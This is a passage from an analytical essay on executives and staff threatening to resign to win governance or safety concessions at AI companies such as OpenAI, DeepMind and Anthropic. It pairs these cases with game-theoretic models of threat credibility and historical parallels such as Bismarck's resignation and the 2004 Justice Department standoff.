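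That autumn Amodei considered quitting over a plan to raise money. According to Mint, Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises a later investigation by Kevin Roose of The Atlantic, who interviewed more than 150 people. Brockman and Sutskever reportedly reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the proceeds for research. In December 2017 Amodei emailed them and other executives that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

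Amodei seems to have opposed that plan only by arguing against it. A few months later, after Musk had left, he set a condition for staying. According to Mint, he and Altman agreed that staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs, and Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that neither man would be in charge, which Altman did.

Amodei soon had doubts about what he had won. At a meeting about reporting lines, Brockman told him that Altman had also made a promise to Brockman and Sutskever, that they could dismiss Altman if they came to think he was performing badly. Amodei felt that this conflicted with Altman's promise to him. Altman could have kept both promises to the letter, because people who can dismiss the boss are not in charge. But Amodei had presumably wanted to end the two men's power over the company, and he had not asked who would be able to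 remove Altman.

The second threat came from his sister, Daniela Amodei. She was leading OpenAI's language project with the researcher Alec Radford, whose work underlies the GPT models, when Brockman asked to join it. She refused. Altman asked her whether there was any way to make it work, and she offered to step down rather than take Brockman on. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way. Dario then listed reasons against Brockman at a staff meeting, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified at being used in his superiors' quarrel. Brockman and Altman reluctantly agreed that Brockman would stay off the project.

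Both Amodei siblings made demands that were easy to meet. Altman had to disappoint two colleagues in one case and one in the other, while losing either sibling would have set back the research OpenAI cared most about. The demands were about who would have authority over whom and had little to do with safety, except that Dario distrusted the people he wanted to exclude. Both accounts come mainly from unnamed people, some of whom now work for rival companies.

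### The departures of 2020

By 2020 Dario Amodei was asking for much more. He had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he had begun recording occasions on which he thought Altman had misled him. On one such occasion, during private testing of GPT-3, Altman sent him a list of approved customers. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned.

The other concerned a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Amodei wanted to ensure that Microsoft could not veto an acquisition of OpenAI, since an acquisition was the most likely way to keep that promise. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei believed that Altman had conceded the point to close the deal, or had never raised it.

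Amodei thought about moving to DeepMind in 2019. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked with him, suggested that they leave with the colleagues who cared about safety and start their own company. Seven people had agreed by the time Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying, which included a veto for the safety team over new product releases. He expected Altman to refuse but hoped the conditions would at least push him into a compromise. Meanwhile the seven set up a private channel on Slack, the office messaging service, and called it "BATNA", a business-school term for an outside option that stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

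Altman did not meet the conditions, and the group hired lawyers to settle the terms of what they called a divorce. They could recruit OpenAI employees for a few weeks and then had to stop for a year. They could take some internal research documents, and each side agreed not to disparage the other in public. The seven announced their departure at a staff video meeting in December 2020. OpenAI removed them from the call, closed their email accounts and locked their laptops.

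Amodei's threat to resign was probably among the most credible of its kind, because he had colleagues who would leave with him and a plan for what they would do next. He still did not get the veto. Perhaps Altman thought granting it would harm OpenAI more than losing seven people would. He may also have suspected that they would leave even if he granted it, since someone who has concluded that the head of a company cannot be trusted with AGI has little reason to rely on him to respect a veto. If Amodei would have left with or without the reform, the probability of his leaving (q) was high, but a concession would not have lowered it.

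Amodei and OpenAI have explained their split differently. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. When he left, OpenAI said it supported the move and that he and his colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI's account makes the split sound like an amicable difference in emphasis, and neither side mentioned a veto in these statements.

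Both sides were harsher in private. According to 龙, Amodei considered Altman a two-faced manipulator, while people at OpenAI have called the Amodeis power-hungry and accused them of showing off their virtue. One former colleague complained that Dario had learned to win any argument by saying that safety made his way morally right. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises reporting by Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, which Mint also carried. She found plenty of evidence that Anthropic's founders left over safety, but also a long series of slights, such as Amodei's exclusion from a meeting with Barack Obama.

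The safety explanation seems sound but incomplete. If Amodei had wanted only recognition, he would have asked for a better title, and the veto was a specific reform that would have restrained OpenAI even after the people involved had left. But it would also have let Amodei's allies block Altman's products, so Altman could reasonably see it as a bid for power. OpenAI didn't give a board committee the power to delay a release until nearly four years later. By then Amodei was running a competitor, which gave OpenAI another reason to release products quickly.

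### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Hassabis founded with two others in 2010, had its best opportunity to set conditions before Google bought it in January 2014. Facebook had reportedly wanted to buy it too, so the founders could refuse a buyer whose terms they disliked. They got Google to make two safety promises, that it would not put their technology to military use and that it would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google never said who was on that board, which reportedly met only once.

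The founders then spent years seeking something stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021, citing people familiar with the talks, that the founders had sought an independent legal structure for DeepMind. One idea was to use a form designed for nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google had called off the talks, and DeepMind's staff learned this in April 2021. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

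Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders could have taken the whole laboratory to another buyer. After the sale they could still resign, but Google owned the models and computers and held the employment contracts. DeepMind also depended on its owner's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed a backer willing to cover losses of that size for a long time.

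The Journal described a long negotiation and did not report an ultimatum. If Hassabis told Google that he would leave unless DeepMind became independent, he would be the only chief executive of an AI organisation in the public record to have made such a threat. His departure would certainly have hurt Google, which had reason to keep him content in other ways. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put him in charge of the combined group. This gave him more influence over Google's AI than he had in 2014, but Google could replace him.

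Of these disputes, DeepMind's was the most clearly about who should govern AI. Google had a respectable reason to refuse, since it had paid for the laboratory and, if it agreed, would go on paying for research it could no longer direct. A founder who wants an independent board has the most leverage before the sale, when the buyer still needs her signature.

### Emmett Shear's condition

About a day after Shear became OpenAI's interim chief executive, he reportedly told people close to the company that he would leave if the board could not clearly explain to him, with documents, why it had dismissed Altman. Bloomberg reported this on 21 November 2023, citing unnamed sources. Shear had already promised the staff that he would hire an independent investigator within 30 days.

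His position was unusually strong for a newcomer. The directors had lost their first interim chief executive over the weekend and would have struggled to find a fourth person to run OpenAI that week. He also had little to lose, since he had taken the post only days before and had a career elsewhere. In the model's terms, both q and L were high. His demand should have been easy to meet if the directors had evidence they were willing to show, and they did have Sutskever's 52 pages.

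It is not publicly known whether Shear was shown the document. Altman was back by that night, so Shear never had to carry out his threat. He wrote that he was "deeply pleased" with the outcome. The agreement that ended the crisis included an outside investigation of the kind he had wanted. But Altman's supporters, Microsoft and the remaining directors were all pressing for a settlement, so crediting Shear with any particular part of it would be a guess.

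Shear is the only sitting chief executive in these cases whom the press has reported as threatening to resign, but he wanted the directors to give their reasons for dismissing Altman rather than make a safety reform. When he became chief executive, he had said that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models.

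### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held to a restriction under pressure. The company refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by moving to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which could force Pentagon contractors to stop using its products.

Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and its investors disagreed about what it should do in its standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) interviewed six of them for Fortune in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought Anthropic had to be realistic about adversaries pursuing the same capabilities with fewer limits. Patrick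 Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected Anthropic to gain more in support than it lost in contracts, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not.

The largest of the roughly 270 investors mattered more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up. He also met Amodei. The investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution. Mathews cites press reports for these details, and none of them describes an investor threatening to withdraw money or have Amodei removed. One of the six had recently sold their stake, but Mathews does not connect the sale with the dispute.

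The investors had some unused power, since a large enough majority of them could at that time end Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But they would have had to agree, and many had bought shares because of the company's reputation for safety. The company also had fresh cash. The disputed contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue. The threat to investors was the designation, and opinions differed widely on how broadly it would apply.

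On 4 March The Information published a leaked staff memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator. Officials had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and the memo made them angrier, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*. Amodei apologised the next day and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", but he kept the restrictions. Albergotti argued that the board would be shortsighted to replace him with a professional manager, but this is a columnist's opinion and not evidence that the directors were considering it.

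The dispute was about whether a supplier can limit what a government does with its product. Investors disagreed about the commercial risk, and some also about the principle. Amodei's refusal shows that a chief executive can maintain an expensive position while large shareholders look for a compromise, at least when the company is rich and those shareholders do not act together. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August.

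Anthropic was less firm about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. It weakened the policy in February, a change Voss attributes to competitive pressure. A chief executive may find it easier to refuse a customer whose demands his staff consider wrong than to keep safeguards when competition makes them look like delays.

### OpenAI's staff and Greg Brockman

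OpenAI's employees put pressure on its president, Greg Brockman, in 2026 over a political donation. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which supports congressional candidates who favour the AI industry. It is a super PAC, an American campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Brockman said he was acting in a personal capacity, but some employees thought OpenAI's leaders were trying to block regulation of AI.

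OpenAI staff first took their concerns to Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, who is responsible for the company's political work. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites an employee's description of a tense meeting with him in May, at which staff pressed OpenAI to clarify its links with Leading the Future. According to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), which summarises leaked Slack messages published by Semafor, employees warned that the connection was harming OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to rivals such as Anthropic.

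According to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), the Semafor article that first published the messages, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a public statement to employees on 1 June. The same day, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time".

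Lovely's headline credits the employees, and so does the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to which some of them later pledged more than $200,000. The employees probably did influence Brockman, since he said in his message that he regretted the effect on the staff. But he may already have been hesitating, in which case the staff gave him a reason to stop. Leading the Future had expected the second payment in the first quarter, and it had not arrived by the end of March, before the meeting with Lehane. Brockman had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

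The employees won fairly modest concessions. The phrase "at this time" leaves Brockman free to give later, and the super PAC Leading the Future already had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The public statement pleased several employees, but Transformer reports that it did not mention Lehane's advice on setting up the group. An operative at an affiliated organisation had described OpenAI as one of his funders, a claim that both the super PAC and OpenAI deny.

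The employees do not appear to have issued an ultimatum. Emarat Al Youm describes a warning that people might leave, which is easier to make than a personal promise to resign. No employee had to prove that she would go, because Brockman only had to believe that some might leave over a donation he could cancel without changing any product. The staff in 2023 made a larger demand, that the board resign, and needed a nearly unanimous letter to get it.

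The dispute was about politics and OpenAI's reputation. It involved safety because the employees disliked a campaign against AI regulation, but they did not get any rule about how the company builds or releases models.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "documented" means that a named person, an official statement or a published message supports the entry.

| Who applied pressure | What they wanted | Did they leave? | What changed | Status |
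|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, OpenAI, 2017–18 | Control of a planned for-profit; failing that, a firm commitment to the nonprofit | Yes; he withheld funding and left the board | The others kept the nonprofit for a time and found other money | Documented in emails; motives disputed |
| Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2018 | Brockman and Sutskever not to be in charge | No | Altman promised, then made a promise to them that Amodei thought contradictory | Reported from unnamed sources |
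| Daniela Amodei, OpenAI, after 2018's promise | Brockman kept off the language project | No | He stayed off it | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Dario Amodei and six colleagues, OpenAI, 2020 | Several conditions, including a safety veto over releases | Yes | No veto; they founded Anthropic | Departure documented; conditions reported from unnamed sources; reasons disputed |
| DeepMind's founders, Google, to 2021 | An independent legal structure | No clear threat reported | Google ended the talks | Reported from unnamed sources |
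| Emmett Shear, OpenAI, 2023 | Written reasons for Altman's dismissal | Altman's return ended his job first | Altman returned, with an outside review to follow | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Some of Anthropic's investors, 2026 | A compromise with the Pentagon | No threat reported | Amodei apologised for a memo and kept the restrictions | Investors' views documented; private talks reported from unnamed sources |
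| OpenAI staff, 2026 | Distance from a super PAC | No collective departure reported | A public statement; no second donation from Brockman | Statement and message documented; cause disputed |

### Why the public cases mislead

The Amodei siblings' two successful threats to leave OpenAI stayed private for years. Altman did not want to publicise that he had given way, and the Amodeis had no reason to embarrass him while they worked together. The threats became public in 2026 because the people involved were by then running rival companies and journalists were writing the history of the feud.

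Failed threats also stay private if the person who made them remains in the job. She doesn't want to tell people that she backed down, and her board would rather keep her. The public is most likely to learn of a threat when the board refuses and she leaves, because a company has to explain why a senior executive has gone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 executives threaten to resign. Boards grant 8 of the demands and refuse 12, and of the 12 executives refused, 4 leave and 8 stay. The public hears about all 4 departures but only 1 of the 8 concessions and 1 of the 8 executives who backed down. Judging by these six cases, one threat in six succeeds, when the true figure is 8 in 20, and four in five refused executives leave, when the true figure is one in three. Public cases would therefore make threats look less effective than they are and the people who make them look more determined.

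Nobody knows how many threats to leave have been made in private, so the real numbers could be quite different, and the table cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Most of the entries concern OpenAI, whose disputes have led to a lawsuit, several books and many accounts from former employees. Companies with quieter staff or stricter confidentiality agreements may have had just as many disputes.

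Protest resignations add to the distortion because they are meant to be public. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 and published an essay calling its safety culture broken. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thinks he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. There is no report that he first demanded a specific reform.

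The Irish Times reported that when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic that September, a colleague wrote in a group chat that he was only saying in public what they had all been saying. Some AI workers were also urging top executives to pause development. Outsiders learned about the private argument only after a member of the group left, and they still do not know which requests the executives had already granted.

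The cases show that a credible threat to leave can fail, as Amodei's did in 2020, so being ready to leave is not enough. Altman and Brockman gave way over a promise about who would be in charge, a place on a project and a donation, which they could concede without changing how OpenAI made its decisions. OpenAI's leaders and Google refused demands that would have transferred lasting control over the organisation or its releases. This pattern fits the model, in which a larger c makes refusal more likely, but with so few cases it could also reflect chance or which stories people chose to tell.

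A director who has to judge a threat to leave would learn more from people who have sat on similar boards. Former directors and chief executives may be willing to describe in confidence the demands they granted before outsiders heard of them, and how they judged whether the threats were serious.

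## Why repeated threats lose force

Dario Amodei's threat to leave OpenAI succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2020. The later demand was far larger, which may fully explain the difference. But a chief executive's second threat can fail even when she asks for no more than she got the first time. The board may have seen her back down, become less dependent on her, or heard so many threats that it doubts all of them, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

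In the one-round model, the board believed there was a 0.3 chance (q) that she would leave if it refused the reform, and that it would lose 100 (L) if she did. Refusing therefore meant an expected loss of 30. Granting the reform meant a loss of only 20 (c), so the board granted it.

The directors could have reached the figure of 0.3 from these beliefs. She is equally likely to be resolute or bluffing. A resolute chief executive leaves 60% of the time when the board refuses her, and otherwise stays for a reason such as loyalty to her staff or a child's last year at school. A bluffer never leaves. The chance that she leaves is therefore 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

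### A called bluff

Suppose she begins with a reform that would mean a loss of 40 for the board. Refusing has an expected loss of only 30, so the board refuses, and she stays.

Picture 100 boards in this position, 50 with a resolute chief executive and 50 with a bluffer. After the refusals, 30 of the resolute ones leave. The other 20 stay, along with all 50 bluffers. A board whose chief executive has stayed should therefore put the chance that she is resolute at 20 in 70. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

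(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.286

The new q is 0.286 × 0.6, or 0.171, so refusing her again has an expected loss of 17.1. If she now asks for a reform that carries a loss of 20, the board refuses, although it would have agreed if she had asked for it first. If she stays a second time, the chance that she is resolute falls to 0.138 and q falls to 0.083.

The directors have reasoned correctly but may still be wrong about her, since 20 of the 70 who stayed were resolute. She can limit the damage by showing that her reason for staying was temporary, or by giving up something valuable, such as a bonus, when the board refuses. She would have been safer not opening with a demand that the board was likely to refuse.

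A chief executive with a reputation for meaning what she says loses more credibility when she fails to carry out a threat. If resolute chief executives left 90% of the time when refused, q, the board's estimate of the chance that she will leave if refused, would start at 0.45. It would drop to 0.082 after one refusal that she did not act on.

### A board that has prepared

Suppose the board grants her first demand. It learns nothing about whether she would have left, because she never had to choose. But the directors have noticed how much they depend on her. Over the next year they groom a successor, introduce other executives to the main funders and make sure somebody else understands the contracts for computing power, which reduces L from 100 to 60.

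When she makes the same demand again, the board's expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × 60, or 18. Accepting the reform would mean a loss of 20, so it refuses. Nobody's belief about her has changed. She may be entirely sincere, and the directors may still think she is.

A more forceful threat would work only if it raised q above a third. It would probably be easier to scale back the reform until the board loses less than 18 from it.

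Preparation helps the board little against modest demands. For the reform that would lose the board 20, it reduces the loss only to 18. If the chief executive demanded something that would lose the board 40, which it would refuse in any case, preparation would reduce the expected loss from 30 to 18. A board has most reason to prepare if it expects large demands, or if she might leave for other reasons, such as illness. It may also prepare badly. A deputy whom the researchers would not follow does little to reduce L, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023 when their interim chief executive tried to rehire the man she was replacing.

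Whether having a ready successor is good for safety depends on what the chief executive wants. If she has been using her importance to push through risky releases, a ready successor lets the directors refuse them again. If she has been holding models back, a successor who is keener to launch them removes the main obstacle. DeepMind's founders lost their leverage over Google more abruptly, when they sold it the laboratory.

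### Threatening too often

Directors can also learn from the threats themselves, even if they grant every demand. Suppose bluffers threaten to leave in every dispute, because they lose nothing by it, while resolute chief executives threaten to leave only in the half of disputes that are worth leaving over. After the chief executive's first threat, the board still thinks the two types are equally likely, so q is 0.3.

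Suppose the chief executive threatens again in the next dispute. Of 100 chief executives like her, all 50 bluffers would make a second threat, but only 25 of the 50 resolute ones would. The chance that she is resolute is now 25 in 75, or one in three, and q is 0.2. A third threat in a third dispute lowers the chance to one in five and q to 0.12.

The result depends on whether bluffers or resolute chief executives threaten more often. If bluffers feared being found out and threatened in half of their disputes, while resolute chief executives threatened in all of theirs, q would rise to 0.4 at the second threat and 0.48 at the third. The board's own conduct affects which case is closer to the truth. If it gives way every time, bluffers have no reason to hold back, and later threats become less informative.

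The subject of the threats should matter too. If a chief executive has said three times that she will not run the company without outside testing, she seems to have a firm limit. If she has also threatened to leave over her deputy's salary and the location of an office, the threats look more like a habit. Under the assumptions that make frequent threats look weak, she can regain credibility by accepting defeat in a minor dispute without mentioning resignation. Someone who is bluffing could do the same, so directors shouldn't read too much into a single quarter without threats.

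| Situation | q | L | Expected loss from refusing | A reform costing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threat | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Granted |
| After a called bluff | 0.171 | 100 | 17.1 | Refused |
| After the board prepares a successor | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | Refused |
| Second threat, if bluffers threaten more often | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | On the borderline |
| Third threat, if bluffers threaten more often | 0.12 | 100 | 12 | Refused |

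In practice, a board may be learning and preparing at the same time. After it has called one bluff and spent a year grooming a successor, its expected loss from refusing would be only about 10.

### Goodwill and new directors

Repeated threats have two further effects that are harder to quantify. Directors who trust a chief executive usually accept her account of what a reform will involve, and they tolerate some of its drawbacks because they want to keep working with her. Each threat reduces that goodwill. Directors begin to ask what she will want next and to treat every request as a possible precedent, so a reform that once seemed minor now seems a major concession. They may also discuss important matters without her, which leaves her less informed when she next has to judge what they would accept.

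The directors also change. Those who remember how close the chief executive came to leaving retire, and their successors have only heard about it. New directors may have joined because they thought the old board was too easily frightened. But turnover can also help her, because new directors have not seen her back down and have no old grievance, and she may have had a say in choosing them.

### When firmness builds credibility

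Economists have also studied how repeated confrontations can make a party's threats more credible. The usual example is a chain store that faces a possible rival in one town after another. If a rival opens a shop, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. A price war in the first town might deter rivals in the others.

The economist Reinhard Selten considered a chain store that faces a possible rival in each of several towns, one after another, and threatens a price war against any that enters. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so a sensible chain shares the market, and the last rival knows this. A price war in the town before it would therefore deter nobody, so the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never starts a price war.

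Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show that a small doubt is enough to overturn this result. In their model, rivals think the chain might be "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war. An ordinary, or "weak", chain then has a reason to fight early rivals so that later ones keep thinking it might be strong. Suppose a rival gains half a unit from sharing a market and loses half a unit in a war. If rivals see a one-in-ten chance that the chain is strong, they all stay out until only three towns remain. Even if they see only a one-in-a-thousand chance, they stay out while more than ten towns remain.

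The rival in the third town from the end enters. A strong chain always fights, while a weak one fights a third of the time at this stage. If the chain fights, the rivals' estimate of the probability that it is strong rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), or 0.25. If it shares the market instead, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, because a strong chain would never share. A called bluff did less damage in the earlier example because even resolute chief executives sometimes stay.

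Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, an established firm always earns more in a given market by sharing it than by fighting a rival, but rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. A reputation for fighting therefore deters later rivals. The firm will pay more to acquire this reputation the longer it can use it and the more it values future profits.

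Both models fit a board better than a chief executive. A chain that carries out its threat stays in business and can use the reputation it has earned, but a chief executive who carries out a threat to resign is no longer there to use hers. She can build a reputation for firmness only in other ways, such as turning down money, refusing to sign a launch approval, or having left an earlier job. Anthropic's directors presumably find it easier to believe Dario Amodei because he left OpenAI when it refused his conditions.

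A board that faces repeated demands has a reason to stand firm that the one-round model leaves out, because giving way may bring more demands. In a single round, the board loses 20 by granting a reform and expects to lose 30 by refusing, so it does better to grant it. But if granting it would bring two more demands of the same size, and the board granted those too, it would lose 60 in all. Refusing would then be better if it ended the demands. Other people, including the heads of research and security, may also be watching and could make their own demands if they see that threats work.

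Standing firm to discourage future threats is dangerous for a mission-driven board because it could lead directors to reject a good safety reform in order to look tough. They can avoid this by judging the reform on its merits and recording why they accepted it, or by adopting it before anybody mentions leaving. The case for standing firm is also weak if the chief executive already knows how the directors will behave, because she then learns nothing from their firmness.

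In both models, later challengers can see how earlier ones fared, but a confidential settlement can't build a reputation among people who never hear of it. Firmness also stops being worthwhile as the final dispute approaches. For example, a director whose term ends in the spring has little to gain from a refusal that hurts now and will mostly help the next board.

Kreps and Wilson also consider two opponents who are each unsure whether the other is weak, which makes the game resemble "chicken". In each round, a weak side has only a small chance of giving in, because giving in would mean losing every later round too. Both sides can therefore lose heavily over something neither cares much about. A chief executive and a board who have each backed down once are at some risk of this, since each may feel unable to back down again.

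### When success makes a chief executive stronger

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, give another reason to expect a chief executive's power to grow. She has more bargaining power over who fills board vacancies when the directors think she is more able than her possible successors.

In their model, the chief executive first runs the firm for a period, and the directors use the results to revise their opinion of her ability. They may replace her, or keep her and bargain over her pay and the board's membership. The board then decides whether to pay for more information about her, which might lead it to dismiss her after all. A more independent board is more likely to investigate, so a chief executive who wants to keep her job prefers a less independent one.

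A chief executive who has done well can ask for more money or a friendlier board, while one who has done badly risks losing her job. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, explain why directors give more ground on the board's independence than on pay. The directors regard the current membership as about right, and a small change from what they think best does little harm, whereas an extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar.

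Lee (2014), in *Board Dynamics*, reads the model as resting on an able chief executive's threat to leave if the board does not yield. In the terms used here, success raises L because any replacement would be a larger step down, and this can make up for lost credibility. After the called bluff, q was 0.171 and a reform costing 20 failed. The same reform would succeed if good results raised L above about 117.

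There is some evidence for this effect, but not much. Adams and colleagues cite several studies in which successful or long-serving chief executives had less independent boards, though in one of them longer-serving chief executives had more independent boards, a difference that could have been due to chance. Most of these studies compared different companies, so they cannot show that any particular chief executive gained power over time.

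*CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) covers more than 16,000 chief executives of American companies from 1918 to 2011. Boards became less independent the longer a chief executive served, especially after strong results, but the independent share of the board fell by only about 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, a typical board of ten would take about 70 years to lose one independent director. The relation disappeared after 2002, when the stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Long-serving chief executives then became more likely to chair the board as well, so some of their influence may have shifted to that role.

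Lee estimated a model on large American companies between 1998 and 2006 and found that differences in ability explained less than half of the variation in board independence. Personal ties between directors and the chief executive also mattered, so a chief executive may be hard to dismiss because the directors like her, whatever they think of her results.

Directors may also overestimate how much they need their chief executive. Graham and colleagues found that when a chief executive died in office, the share return was about 3% higher if that person had been powerful, meaning a founder, a board chair or someone with long service, than if they had been less powerful. If powerful executives had been as hard to replace as their power implied, investors should have been more worried by their deaths. Investors don't measure safety, so the finding doesn't apply directly to an AI developer. It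 is still a good reason for a board to estimate for itself what it would lose if a founder left before giving way to them.

Hermalin and Weisbach's effect will be strong in an AI organisation only if the chief executive's record improves faster than the supply of successors and the chief executive has some influence over who joins the board. Jesse Fried has remarked that Altman selected OpenAI's current directors, which suggests that Altman has had such influence. The effect should be weaker at Anthropic, because its Trust elects three directors without the founders' consent.

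The predictions therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a chief executive can become more powerful while her threats become less believable, particularly if the directors do what she wants before she asks. Her threats are likely to weaken when the board has seen her stay after a refusal or has found a good replacement. Frequent threats should hurt her most when she risks little by making them and they cover unrelated subjects. Firmness helps whoever can show it and keep their position, provided the right people notice and many disputes still lie ahead.

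### Bismarck and three emperors

Otto von Bismarck threatened to resign more often than almost any other politician, and he stayed in office for 28 years, first as Prussia's prime minister and then also as Germany's chancellor. According to *Germany's Godfather*, the Washington Examiner's review of Jonathan Steinberg's biography, Steinberg counts these threats and considers them, along with Bismarck's illnesses and unauthorised absences, "ingenious tactics" that Bismarck used to get his way when the king refused him.

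This counts against the view that repeated threats must lose force. Wilhelm I, king of Prussia and later German emperor, heard Bismarck's threats for a quarter of a century and kept him throughout. The number of threats doesn't show how many succeeded, so they may have lost some force without costing Bismarck his job. But the more likely explanation is that L stayed high. Bismarck had led the unification of Germany, and Wilhelm had little reason to think that anyone else could do as well. Hermalin and Weisbach's model would predict something similar.

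According to The National Interest's *A House That Bismarck Built*, Bismarck had no real basis of power apart from his hold on Wilhelm I. Wilhelm died in 1888, and so did his son Friedrich III after a very short reign. The throne passed to Wilhelm II, who was 29 and disagreed with Bismarck about how to treat striking workers and the Social Democrats.

Bismarck tried to make himself necessary again. Delbrück (1912), in *Bismarck's Last Political Idea*, discussed evidence that he had planned to provoke a parliamentary and constitutional crisis, and possibly a military one, so that the young emperor would need him. In the model's terms, he was trying to raise L by making the state more fragile. The historian Lynn Abrams thinks his apparent intention to engineer such a crisis was the immediate cause of his fall. She also notes that Wilhelm II had twice asked for his resignation letter and accepted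 it without hesitation when it came.

On 15 March 1890, Emperor Wilhelm told Bismarck to draft a decree cancelling an 1852 order that required the other ministers to deal with the king through the prime minister. Without the order, the emperor could consult and instruct them directly. In *Bismarck’s Letter of Resignation (March 18, 1890)*, Bismarck replied that he could not be responsible for the government's policy on those terms. He wrote that he had hardly needed the order under the two previous emperors, both now dead, because his colleagues knew that he had their confidence. He added that he would have offered to resign earlier if he had not believed that Wilhelm wanted to use his experience.

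Bismarck's resignation in 1890 was really a dismissal, and it happened because there was a new emperor, not because Bismarck had threatened to resign too often. Wilhelm II was not calling a bluff, and he had not spent decades learning to discount threats made to his grandfather. He valued keeping Bismarck much less than his grandfather had, and may have wanted him gone. A chief executive whose influence rests on one admiring chair or one large donor is exposed in the same way. If she tries to protect herself by refusing to train a deputy or by keeping the funders to herself, she gives the board a good reason to remove her.

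### The US Justice Department in 2004

In March 2004, officials at the US Justice Department concluded that there was no adequate legal basis for part of a secret surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had authorised after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, who was acting in his place, refused to certify the programme. Two of Bush's senior aides then went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft, who also refused. The White House renewed the programme without the department's approval.

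Comey told a Senate committee in 2007 that he had prepared to resign and had expected others to go with him, including FBI director Robert Mueller. Both men stayed after Bush met them on 12 March and agreed to changes that would satisfy the department.

Almost everything in the one-round model favoured a concession. The officials had a specific legal objection and had refused to give way under pressure, so q was high. Their departure would have done enormous damage, because the head of the FBI and the leaders of the Justice Department would have left together in an election year over a programme the public did not know about. Bush could concede and still keep most of the programme, which limited c.

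The officials made the threat once, over a matter at the centre of their duties. That fits the advice to save such threats for serious matters, but it doesn't show that a second threat would have failed. The case also doesn't show how much of their success came from acting together, from the law or from the approaching election. It may be a poor guide for directors whose chief executive threatens to resign alone over a disputed judgement about risk.

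There seems to be no systematic evidence on this question. The large studies of boards record who held which seats, for how long and with what results, but not who threatened to leave. Adams and colleagues observe that directors' behaviour is hard to see without detailed fieldwork and even harder to measure. A proper test would need a record of private threats and of how burdensome each demand was. Until somebody collects one, the calculations above are best used to work out what to look for.

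### Signs that a threat is losing force

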